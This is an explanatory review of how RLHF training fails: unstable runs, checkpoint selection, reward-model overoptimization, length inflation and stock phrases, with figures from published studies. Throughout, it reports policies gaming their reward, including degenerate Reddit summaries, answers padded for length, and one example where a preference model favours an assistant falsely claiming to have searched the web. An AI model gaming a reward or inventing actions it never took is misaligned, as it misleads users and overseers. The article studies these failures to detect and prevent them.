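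The team couldn't identify the cause. It suspected the judge's verdicts, the seed or both, but two seeds were too few to tell which. It also warned that results often vary more between checkpoints of the same run than between training conditions, so a difference between two recipes measured only at step 100 might be due to chance.

These runs also cast doubt on a proposed alarm based on the share of groups with identical rewards. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, that share stayed below 35% in stable runs and passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell. *Jev-as-a-Reward* gives the share on harmful prompts for 12 Llama runs. It was 67% or more over the whole of training in each of them, so an alarm set at 50% would have gone off in all 12. Only two of those runs had a very deep drop in safety, and they were not the two with the highest share, 92%. The share is still worth logging, but each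 team has to find out what is normal for its own reward.

### The best checkpoint and the last one

Suppose a run starts from a supervised model with 60% accuracy and the team saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. The numbers are invented.

| Step | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64% | 68% | 71% | 69% | 40% | 38% | 37% |

The run is a failure if judged by its final accuracy of 37%, which is far worse than the starting model's, but a success if judged by its best checkpoint, since the team can release the copy from step 300. Accuracy stays more than 5 points below its peak from step 500 to step 700, so the run also meets the accuracy condition, which requires 200 consecutive steps. If the team had stopped at step 600, the drop would have lasted only 100 steps and the run would not have met that condition.

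A training run can produce a good model before it collapses. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* tested a published method, ReCut, which reached 87.6% on MATH-500 at step 400 with 55% fewer tokens than the original model, then fell to 65.6% by step 1,200. The paper's own method didn't collapse and finished at 88.4% with 62% fewer tokens. The 0.8-point gap between that result and ReCut's at step 400 is well within chance on a 500-question test. A developer who wanted only a model could have used either, but one who wanted a dependable method would prefer the paper's, because it doesn't depend on stopping training before a collapse.

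Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score also tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 85% and are tested on 500 questions. The standard error is 1.6 points, and if the errors were independent, the highest score would exceed the true accuracy by about 2.5 points on average. The real bias is smaller, because the checkpoints answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. Choosing the checkpoint on one test and reporting its score on another removes this bias. Small tests make the problem worse, and Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the number of samples rose from 36 to 500.

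The choice matters in the NVIDIA results, where versions differ by about two points and each is shown at its own best step. The results are good evidence about which checkpoint to keep, but they are incomplete evidence about stability because they omit the scores after collapse and the steps at which it happened.

### Missing denominators

To calculate a failure rate, we need the number of runs a team launched and the number that failed under a stated rule. None of the studies above that used human preferences reports both numbers. Verma calls the published record of the field "the small fraction of runs that worked". If that is right, a failure rate calculated from published papers will be much too low.

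Suppose teams launch 100 runs, 30 of which fail, and publish all 70 successes but only 6 of the failures. A reader would then estimate a failure rate of 8% (6 of 76 runs), when the true rate is 30%. Reading more papers wouldn't correct the estimate, because the unpublished runs don't appear in any of them. Failure rates in studies of failure are biased upward, because the researchers set out to make runs break.

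Omitting unstable runs also distorts comparisons between methods. The two seeds in the accuracy table above finished at 84.4% and 59.6%, averaging 72.0%. A paper that discarded the second as unstable would report 84.4% for the same recipe. Leaving out a whole model size, as Anthropic did, or some rows of a table, as a study of answer length discussed later did, can similarly distort a trend.

A team may honestly leave pilot runs, out-of-memory crashes, and the many short runs used to choose settings out of its count, though all of them could count as launches. The definition of failure matters at least as much. *Jev-as-a-Reward* gives stability figures for 20 runs in its main setting, including the lowest safety score that each reached over any 25 steps after the first 25. The score is the share of responses to harmful requests that a separate AI model did not label unsafe. With a cutoff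 of 0.6, 2 of the 20 runs failed, and with a cutoff of 0.75, 5 did. None failed if failure means finishing with a higher HarmBench attack rate than the original model.

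## Did an independent judge agree with the reward? Overoptimized models

A training run can be stable, with reward rising smoothly to the last step, and still produce a model that people like less than the one it started from. Researchers call such a model overoptimized because training continued after higher reward-model scores stopped meaning better output.

### How the score can rise while the output gets worse

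The reward model learns from a limited sample of text, and the policy can write text that the sample doesn't cover. Suppose ordinary answers to some prompt all score 2, while a strange kind of gibberish scores 5 because no labeler has ever rejected an example of it. Suppose also that the starting model writes this gibberish once in a million answers. A dataset the size of the one Stiennon and colleagues collected, about 65,000 comparisons of two summaries each, would probably contain no gibberish, so the reward model would look accurate on any test drawn from the same data.

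A policy that trains for 2 million episodes, as Ziegler's did, should write the gibberish about twice by chance. Each time, the gibberish earns far more reward than the value network predicted, so PPO makes similar text more likely. The policy then writes it more often, and PPO raises its probability again. The KL penalty determines where this stops. The best possible policy reweights the starting model toward high scores, so the gibberish, which scores 3 points higher than ordinary answers, becomes more likely relative to them by a factor of $e^{3/\beta}$.

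| $\beta$ | Factor gained | Share of gibberish | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.002% | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 million | 77% | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 10 trillion | almost 100% | 5.0 |

A team that watched only the average score would conclude that $\beta = 0.1$ gave the best model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, describes two standard explanations for such errors. The first, which applies to this example, is that training leads the policy to produce text unfamiliar to the reward model, which scores it unreliably. The second is that the reward model learned a misleading pattern from the comparisons, so it also scores familiar text wrongly. Fresh comparisons of the policy's current output can correct the first problem but may reproduce the second.

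Either way, the error is part of the score, so no statistic calculated from that score can expose it. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved but not whether it has improved. To detect a decline, researchers need a judge with different errors. They can use a test with known answers, another AI model, a reward model trained on different data, or people who compare fresh outputs.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues studied direct preference optimization (DPO) and two similar methods, which train the policy directly on the comparisons. They trained summarizers of three sizes with seven penalty strengths and used GPT-4 to compare their summaries with human-written ones. The win rate typically rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most of the largest models performed best after only a quarter of the training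 data. One method, IPO, showed little or no decline at that size when the team compared finished models. Each policy also implies a reward. Among models of the same size, how accurately that reward predicted labelers' choices had no visible relation to the win rate, so the team could not have found the peak from its training statistics.

### The deliberate breakdown of 2020

Stiennon and colleagues used an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters to train policies under progressively weaker KL penalties. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones, and the team compared the labelers' judgments with the reward model's predictions.

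| Strength of optimization | Reward model's prediction | Labelers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Summaries improve | Summaries improve |
| Stronger | Summaries keep improving | Summaries fall short of the prediction |
| Strongest | Best summaries of all | Summaries get worse as the score rises |

At the strongest optimization settings, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences, so a team that chose the policy with the highest score would have chosen one of the worst.

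The published samples come from a policy with a KL divergence of 250. For a post by a 28-year-old Reddit user who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and later includes a demand to change "this dumbass shitty ass policy pls". All eight samples contain "negatively effecting", "dumbass" and "pls", but they still convey the rough gist of each post.

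A separate test suggests where the pleas for help came from. The team took human-written summaries from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to each. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher only 34% of the time. Strong optimization could well have turned this mild bias toward the added question into a "pls" in every summary, though the team didn't test that link.

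A larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, got 75% of these comparisons right. But on another test, it scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the small model. Increasing the model's size changed the weaknesses that a policy could exploit rather than simply reducing them.

The team deliberately overoptimized these policies, so the experiment shows what can happen in RLHF but not how often. The two policies behind the paper's main results had KL divergences of 18 and 14. In a 50-token summary, a divergence of 250 means the policy was typically about 150 times as likely as the supervised model to choose each token.

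The team also tried best-of-$N$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ summaries and involves no training. Its KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or 5.2 for the best of 512. Reaching 250 this way would take about $10^{109}$ summaries. Comparing the methods by KL exaggerates the difference somewhat, because PPO moves further from the starting model for the same gain. When the two methods reached the same average reward, labelers found their summaries about equally good even though the PPO policy had the higher divergence, so no single KL value marks the start of overoptimization.

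The reward agreed better with human judgment in the main results. When labelers compared pairs of summaries from the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, the reward model of the same size matched their choices 62% of the time. Labelers matched each other 60% of the time, so on this policy's output the reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler's choice did.

### Two preference models from one set of labels

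Bai and colleagues say a rigorous test is to save copies of the policy during training and have people compare them, which they did for some of their models. A policy that scores 1 point higher than another on the preference model is predicted to win 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of 174 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. Elo ratings based on the labelers' comparisons rose considerably during training, but not by the amount the preference-model scores predicted.

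Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so the team also devised a cheaper test. It split its comparisons in half and trained separate preference models on each half. It then trained policies against first-half models and scored their output with second-half models, which played no part in the policies' training. In one experiment, the team trained policies of all seven sizes against a preference model with 52 billion parameters, and in another, it trained each policy against a preference model of its own size. Second-half models of all seven sizes scored every policy, giving 49 sets of scores per experiment.

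The preference models trained on the two halves of the data gave similar scores at first. After about 150,000 training samples, the model that supplied the reward began to give higher scores than the other. Larger preference models were more robust than small ones, and policies trained against small ones eventually received low scores from the largest. The KL penalty did little to prevent this. The team set its coefficient at 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward.

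The gap between the two scores shows that part of the reward gain came from an error specific to one half of the data. It doesn't show that the policy was getting worse, because the second score can keep rising, but more slowly than the first.

Bai and colleagues warn that the test isn't conclusive, since both preference models may make the same mistakes. In one of their examples, an assistant can either say it doesn't know how US presidential elections work or falsely claim to have searched the web and state that there are 270 electors in all (there are 538). The team's preference models scored the false answer much higher. If the models from both halves shared this fault, a policy could learn to invent searches while both scores rose together.

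The team suspected that high scores were unreliable because few comparisons covered such good answers, so it collected new comparisons from its latest policies and retrained about once a week. To rule out having more data as the explanation for any improvement, it trained two policies using equal numbers of comparisons, about 44,000 each. One set contained only output from early models, while two-thirds of the other came from improved ones. Labelers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second set, which is good evidence that the shortage of comparisons between good answers was part of the problem.

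Even the newer preference model agreed with labelers less often when the answers were better, on 67% of comparisons between outputs of recent policies versus 74% of those between early outputs. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because good answers are harder to tell apart.

### Learned rewards in 2025 and 2026

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, plots a learned reward rising while performance falls. The reward came from a model that scored helpfulness, and the performance measure was Codeforces, a site for programming contests. DeepSeek used no learned reward models for mathematics, coding and logic, because it had found that they could be exploited in large-scale training. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

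The plot is weaker evidence of a faulty reward than it seems. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model only on questions that did not call for reasoning, so the reward was never meant to measure the programming skill that Codeforces tested. The policy could have become more helpful while getting worse at programming. To show that the helpfulness scores were wrong, DeepSeek would have needed an independent judgment of helpfulness. The case also does not directly involve human feedback, because another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, chose the better answer in the 66,000 training pairs.

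In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a much steeper fall. Their judge assessed general answer quality, which the reward was supposed to represent. They trained Google's small model Gemma2-2B with PPO on a public preference dataset, and the judge, DeepSeek-V3, compared its answers with those of the supervised model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, the policy won 70.5% of comparisons at its best checkpoint, after an adjustment for length. By the end of one pass through the training data, it won 0.1%, although the reward had kept rising.

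When a user asked for slides on chip design in aerospace and defense, the final policy's answer began "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads". Overoptimized text isn't always so easy to recognize. A policy trained on a different dataset was asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas. It responded with fluent praise of Caribbean beaches, and the published excerpt mentions no price.

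The fall to 0.1% may have been partly a breakdown of training rather than exploitation of the reward. Fu and colleagues argue that very high rewards made it hard for PPO's value network to learn, which led to erratic updates. They saw no such divergence with GRPO, which has no value network. The problem began when the average score reached about 6. Capping the reward or raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced it, but either change could have worked by stabilizing the value network or by limiting exploitation.

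The team had also tuned its settings to keep the reward growing, which makes overoptimization more likely than tuning for good answers would.

### Which judge, how large a gap and which checkpoint?

In these studies, a run counts as a failure when the reward diverges from a judge that the researchers chose, so the choice of judge limits what they can find. Human comparisons of fresh outputs come closest to measuring what RLHF is meant to achieve, but they are expensive, and people often disagree. An AI judge is cheap enough for many comparisons. In their reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work, Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to evaluate models trained with four random seeds at each of three sizes, and they kept the failed runs in their analysis. However, an AI judge may share the reward's biases. For example, DeepSeek could not have used DeepSeek-V3 as an independent check on its helpfulness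 scores, because the training labels came from that model.

The size of the gap matters because a policy can pass its peak and still be much better than its starting model. Gao and colleagues, in earlier experiments on RLHF, fitted the independent judge's score with the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, $R$ is the improvement over the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The derivative is zero at $\log d = a/b - 1$, which is the peak. The improvement disappears at $\log d = a/b$, where $d$ is $e$ times as large and the KL divergence is therefore $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as large. If quality peaks at a divergence of 20, the policy stays better than its starting model until about 148.

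Rafailov and colleagues found that this formula also fitted their own results well, with GPT-4's win rates as the score, but that a parabola in $d$ fitted about equally well. Because a parabola is symmetrical, the improvement would disappear at twice the peak's $d$, or four times its KL divergence, which is 80 in this example. Quality peaks and then declines on both curves, but the point at which training has done more harm than good is very different. "Overoptimized" may therefore mean that a model's reward and the judge's score have diverged, that its quality has passed its peak, or that it is now worse than the model it started from.

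The criterion can also miss a decline. In Fu's GRPO runs, the win rate and the reward both slipped late in training. Because the two never diverged, the runs don't count as overoptimized, even though earlier checkpoints were better.

As with collapse, the verdict can depend on the checkpoint. Fu's team compared ordinary PPO with eight methods for preventing overoptimization. Its own method, Preference As Reward (PAR), replaces the score $r$ with $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of the supervised model's answer to the same prompt. Like NVIDIA's tanh shaping, this leaves the policy little to gain from extreme scores. These are the length-adjusted win rates for five of the nine methods:

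| Method | Best checkpoint | After one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 70.5% | 0.1% |
| Clipping unusually high or low rewards | 70.6% | 0.0% |
| Merging several reward models | 70.0% | 60.7% |
| Rescaling by the lowest and highest rewards so far | 69.0% | 67.0% |
| PAR | 69.4% | 70.8% |

At their best checkpoints, all nine methods had win rates between 69% and 72%, so none was clearly better than ordinary PPO. By the end of the pass, five had win rates of 0.1% or less. PAR's advantage is that a team can stop training at almost any time and still have a good model. Its last checkpoint beat the one the team had selected as best using a different set of prompts, so differences of a point or two in this table mean little.

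The 70.5% for ordinary PPO also depends on having a second judge. Fu's team found the checkpoint with that result by asking DeepSeek-V3 to compare answers at ten points during training. A team relying on the reward alone would have kept the last checkpoint, which had a higher reward score but almost never won.

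## What did the reward gain consist of? Longer answers

An independent judge can confirm that a policy's answers have improved without showing what improved. Length is the first thing to check, because RLHF often makes answers longer, and both people and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. Some of that preference is reasonable, since a longer answer has room for more information. The rest is length bias, a preference for the longer of two answers that are otherwise equally good.

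### Length in the summaries of 2020

To limit variation in length, Stiennon and colleagues kept only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long. Within that range, their policies still learned to write longer summaries than people had, because labelers preferred longer ones.

To isolate the effect of length, the team fitted a logistic regression that predicted a labeler's choice from which policies wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the expected win rate for summaries of equal length. With this adjustment, the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's win rate against human-written summaries fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between this policy and the supervised model of the same size.

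Two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from something other than length. The third that length explains wasn't all padding, because the regression also removes the benefit of any information that needed the extra words. When labelers rated summaries on separate qualities, the RLHF policies improved most on coverage of the post's important points.

The reward model favored longer summaries slightly more than the labelers did. Given two summaries by the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers chose the longer one 56.9% of the time and the reward model scored it higher 60.3% of the time. The team also had labelers edit existing summaries to improve them, then compared the reward model's scores for the original and edited versions with other labelers' choices. When the edit made the summary longer, the reward model favored the edited version about as often as labelers did (89.2%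 against 88.6%). When the edit made it shorter, the reward model favored it only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for labelers (66.0% and 76.2% in the paper's appendix). Training on this reward model therefore gave a policy less incentive to shorten summaries well than labelers' own judgments would have.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the preference for longer answers from the comparison data to the trained policy. They trained Meta's Llama-7B with PPO on three datasets.

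| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | General questions | Conversation | Technical questions |
| Source of preferences | Human labelers | A language model | Votes on Stack Exchange |
| Preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 80% | 70% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 59 | 203 |
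| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 94 | 257 |

Only the WebGPT dataset contains choices by human labelers. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers and was instructed to make one of them unhelpful, so the preference for longer answers in that dataset doesn't come from people.

The WebGPT labelers chose the longer answer only slightly more than half the time. But when the policy wrote eight answers to one question, the reward model's scores rose closely with their length. To find out why, the team tracked the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. Its confident predictions mostly favored the longer answer, as did the great majority of its confident mistakes. A reward model can therefore learn little from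 most comparisons, yet still pick up an easy pattern such as length and apply it to every answer.

Balancing the data by length helped on some datasets but not others. The team discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, this removed the correlation between reward and length, and the resulting reward model was 61.9% accurate. On WebGPT, it also removed the correlation, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, a correlation of 0.62 remained.

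Two of Singhal's side experiments suggest that PPO alone doesn't explain the longer outputs, which earlier researchers had noticed but largely dismissed as an artifact of the algorithm. DPO, which doesn't use PPO, also lengthened answers on all three datasets. And answers didn't grow when the team ran PPO with a reward model for harmlessness, whose scores fell as answers got longer. This makes sense because refusals are short and usually harmless.

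### Non-length reward gain

Singhal and colleagues then measured how much of the reward gain was left when they compared answers of similar length. They sorted outputs from the starting model and the trained policy into buckets 20 tokens wide and calculated the non-length reward gain:

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $\bar r_b$ is the average reward in bucket $b$ before or after training, $n_b$ is the number of outputs in the bucket from both models, and $n$ is the total number of outputs. An invented example has two buckets and 100 outputs from each model.

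| | Short answers | Long answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80, with reward 1.0 | 20, with reward 2.0 | 1.2 |
| After training | 20, with reward 1.1 | 80, with reward 2.1 | 1.9 |

The total gain is 0.7. Each bucket holds half of the 200 answers and shows a gain of 0.1, so the non-length gain is 0.1, or 14% of the total. The other 0.6 came from moving 60 answers from the short bucket to the long one, where the reward is one point higher.

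These are the results for the three datasets:

| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Share of the total | 2.0% | 27.2% | 53.4% |
| Share with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 19.1% | 56.5% |

The 2.0% is one of the paper's less secure numbers, because a length bucket can't show a difference between the models if it holds outputs from only one, and the two models' lengths hardly overlapped on WebGPT and Stack. The team therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept WebGPT answers to about 120 tokens. The resulting 15.1% is more trustworthy, though it applies to a total gain only a quarter as large. The average rewards elsewhere in the paper also imply different total gains (0.70, 1.10 and 0.69), so all these shares are approximate. Even so, length clearly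 accounts for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

Stack fits the claim less well, because more than half of its reward gain came from something other than longer answers. Singhal's team points out that the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to lengthen them. The reward for answers to technical questions may also depend more on features other than length.

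A more basic objection is that longer answers may be more informative. One WebGPT question asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then went through the other options. That answer is longer and much better, but if the starting model's own long answers also tended to be right, the improvement would be counted as an effect of length. In another example, an explanation of why adults don't roll out of bed grows from one sentence to seven, and most of the additions are speculation. Non-length reward gain can't distinguish these cases because it is calculated entirely from the reward model's scores. A low value shows that the policy improved little except length according to those scores, but it doesn't show that the longer answers were worse.

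### A reward for length alone

If length matters so much, a policy trained only on length should do nearly as well as one trained on preferences. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with a formula:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward depends only on the answer's length and is highest at exactly $L$ tokens. On WebGPT, where $L$ was 156, an answer of 100 tokens earned 0.64 and one of 230 earned 0.53. AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, judged 500 answers per dataset against the starting model's. The table gives each method's win rate, with average length in tokens in parentheses.

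| Method | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 63% (94) | 58% (257) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 64% (98) | 59% (252) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 51% (163) | 58% (248) |
| Longest of 8 answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 52% (117) | 57% (249) |

The first two rows differ by no more than 2 points, which is well within chance variation. The reward models trained on tens of thousands of preferences had no measurable advantage over a one-line formula.

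The simulated judge may itself favor length, as Singhal's team acknowledges, but the last row suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on the formula won 56% with 118 tokens, so something other than length must have improved. The team hypothesizes that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with description. The weaker results without the penalty are consistent with this, but the team didn't examine what the additional text contained. The experiment therefore shows that the reward model wasn't needed, but not why the judge preferred the resulting answers.

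On Stack, choosing the longest answer won almost as often as any kind of training. By this measure, length explains more on Stack than on the other datasets, although Stack had the largest non-length share of the reward gain. Perhaps the other features that raised the reward made little difference to the judge. But the judge didn't always favor longer answers on Stack. A policy trained with the length-balanced reward model wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and beat ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons.

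### Two meanings of failure in one paper

The main criterion in *A Long Way to Go* is that a reward gain explained by length is not the gain the developers intended. The ordinary WebGPT run fails this test, even though its reward rose, its training was stable and the judge preferred its answers. The verdict depends on what the developers wanted, so a team that wanted fuller answers could reasonably call the same run a success.

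The paper's tables use a different criterion for failure. Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO that might restrain length: a stronger KL penalty, rescaled rewards, a penalty on length, and leaving long outputs out of training. With three datasets, that makes 12 combinations, but the table has results for only eight. They excluded the length penalty on WebGPT and Stack, and leaving out long outputs on Stack and RLCD, for "failed reward optimization", meaning that the reward didn't rise during training.

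A run can fail by one of these criteria and pass by the other. If nearly all the available reward comes from length, as on WebGPT, a policy that can't write longer answers should earn little more than it did at the start. Its flat reward is a failure by the tables' standard, but by the headline standard the run has avoided the gain that the paper objects to. Singhal's team treats these runs as further evidence that PPO depended on length, which is a fair reading. However, without the policies' output lengths and win rates, a reader can't tell whether they stayed as good as the starting model or broke down.

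The exclusions also make the remedies look more dependable than they were. In all eight reported combinations, answers were still longer than the starting model's and the reward was lower than with ordinary PPO. The best results were on WebGPT, where rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128 and the policy still won 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, so the judge detected no benefit from the roughly 100 extra tokens. On the other two datasets, the reported remedies won only 41% to 46% of comparisons, so restraining length lowered the judged quality of answers there.

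### Length bias in current reward models

The 2023 finding still holds in part. RLHF against a leading reward model can still double the length of answers, but some reward models no longer prefer longer answers, because developers now choose the models' training data to prevent that preference.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often whether it is short or wordy, but none of the five did. An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct answer about half the time when lengths were similar and much more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models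 had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

One of the newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, led a standard leaderboard for reward models at the time. Although it gave lower scores to wordy mathematics, its scores on a broad set of prompts rose with length, with a correlation of 0.27 compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. This kind of correlation is calculated across different prompts, some of which need longer answers. Training depends more on how the reward model ranks answers to the same prompt. For answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, Fein and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.10 in absolute value, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 of Singhal's reward models, though the prompts and policies differed.

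A weak bias can still have a large effect after enough training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used the same Skywork model to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO, on prompts from a public collection of human preferences. The average answer on Arena-Hard grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. Answers grew even though the team had limited extreme rewards with the same kind of shaping as PAR, a protection against overoptimization.

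To find out whether the length was necessary, the team trained another policy with the reward multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group and $\alpha$ was 0.33. An answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. This policy scored 92.8 with 1,178 tokens, almost exactly the original length. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO even lowered the AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 33.9 while nearly tripling the length, and the length-controlled policy raised it to 44.1. This is better evidence than sorting outputs into buckets, because it shows that a policy can achieve the improvement without the extra length. An AI judge's taste for long answers can't explain it either, since the shorter answers scored higher.

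Li and colleagues also omitted the scores for a competing length penalty from their mathematics experiments, because training with it collapsed.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used this reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the average answer grew only from 192 tokens to 204. They capped answers at 256 tokens during training, which left little room for growth, so their result doesn't contradict Li's.

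In their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues subtracted up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four random seeds per setting. At the strongest setting, answers shrank to 170 tokens and multiple-choice scores held steady, but the share of trivia questions answered correctly fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. RLHF without the penalty had changed neither figure, so the penalty was responsible, although the size of the drop is uncertain because results varied between seeds. A subtracted penalty rewards brevity whether or not the answer is right, whereas Li's multiplier gives a short answer little reward if its original reward was low. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without introducing another.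 A return to normal length is therefore not enough to show that a repair worked.

Output can also grow mostly in a part that the reward model doesn't score. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA reasoning model, says that output length increased rapidly during RLHF, mostly in the model's reasoning. The reward model scored only the final answer, and the developers concluded that this was not reward hacking. The reward model couldn't directly reward longer reasoning, but longer reasoning might still have earned more reward by improving the final answers. The developers considered much of the reasoning redundant for ordinary chat prompts and added a bonus for shorter responses, with separate settings for the reasoning and the answer. When the token count rises, it therefore helps to check which part of the output grew before blaming the reward model.

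## Did one response appear everywhere? Therapy advice, reassurance and goblins

A stock phrase is harder to check for than length, because someone first has to suspect which phrase to count, and each answer that contains it may look fine. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that has little to do with what the particular conversation needs, so identifying one requires more than one answer.

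### How a phrase spreads

A reward model scores one answer to one prompt at a time. The score doesn't depend on the policy's answers to other prompts, so the thousandth use of a phrase is rewarded as much as the first.

Suppose labelers slightly prefer answers that end with a kind sentence, whatever the topic, and the starting model writes that sentence in 1% of its answers. If the sentence adds $\delta$ points to the reward, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of that sentence by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. The table shows the result for $\beta = 0.1$.

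| Bonus $\delta$ | How often labelers prefer the answer with the sentence, other things being equal | Share of the policy's answers with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 99.6% |

A mild preference of 62% is enough to take the sentence from 1% of answers to 60%. A real policy may not reach 60% because training ends first.

New labels may not reverse the trend. Once nearly every answer contains the sentence, most comparisons are between two answers that both have it, so a labeler who is tired of it usually can't vote against it.

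Real reward models do have preferences this general. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write grading instructions that reproduce a reward model's choices. They applied it to two OpenAI reward models, one trained on the preferences of ordinary users and the other on those of experts who knew the company's policies better. The instructions for the first gave credit for affirming the user's sentiment and for warm or confident language, and warmth can earn credit in almost any conversation. The instructions for the second marked down validation that didn't fit the context. These descriptions are approximate, as the instructions for the first reward model matched its choices on about 76% of new pairs.

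*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) connects such preferences to individual words. The researchers compared Meta's Llama before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, and found that human evaluators favored the kinds of words that the assistant used more. They suggest that evaluators who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. That training normally also includes supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison alone can't show which stage increased the use of these words.

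### Therapy advice in Anthropic's early policies

Early in their 2022 project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. For example, the policies recommended therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A labeler who saw this good advice given to someone in serious distress would have no reason to object, but it is useless to a user who is merely annoyed.

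The team traced the problem to how it had collected data. For the helpfulness data, workers chose the more helpful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful reply.

Picking the more harmful of two replies also identifies the less harmful one, so a single comparison loses no information. But the conversation then continued from the harmful reply and got worse with each choice, so after the first turn the data contained no examples of a sophisticated response to a harmful request. The preference model learned what a policy should avoid, but not what a good reply would be. The team had hoped for a "hostage negotiator", its term for a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it.

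Bai and colleagues examined the imbalance by separately scoring a 52-billion-parameter policy's replies to red-teaming and helpfulness prompts. The scores on red-teaming prompts reached the upper tail of those in the harmlessness comparisons, while the scores on helpfulness prompts stayed within the usual range. The team concluded that it had over-optimized for harmlessness and probably under-optimized for helpfulness.

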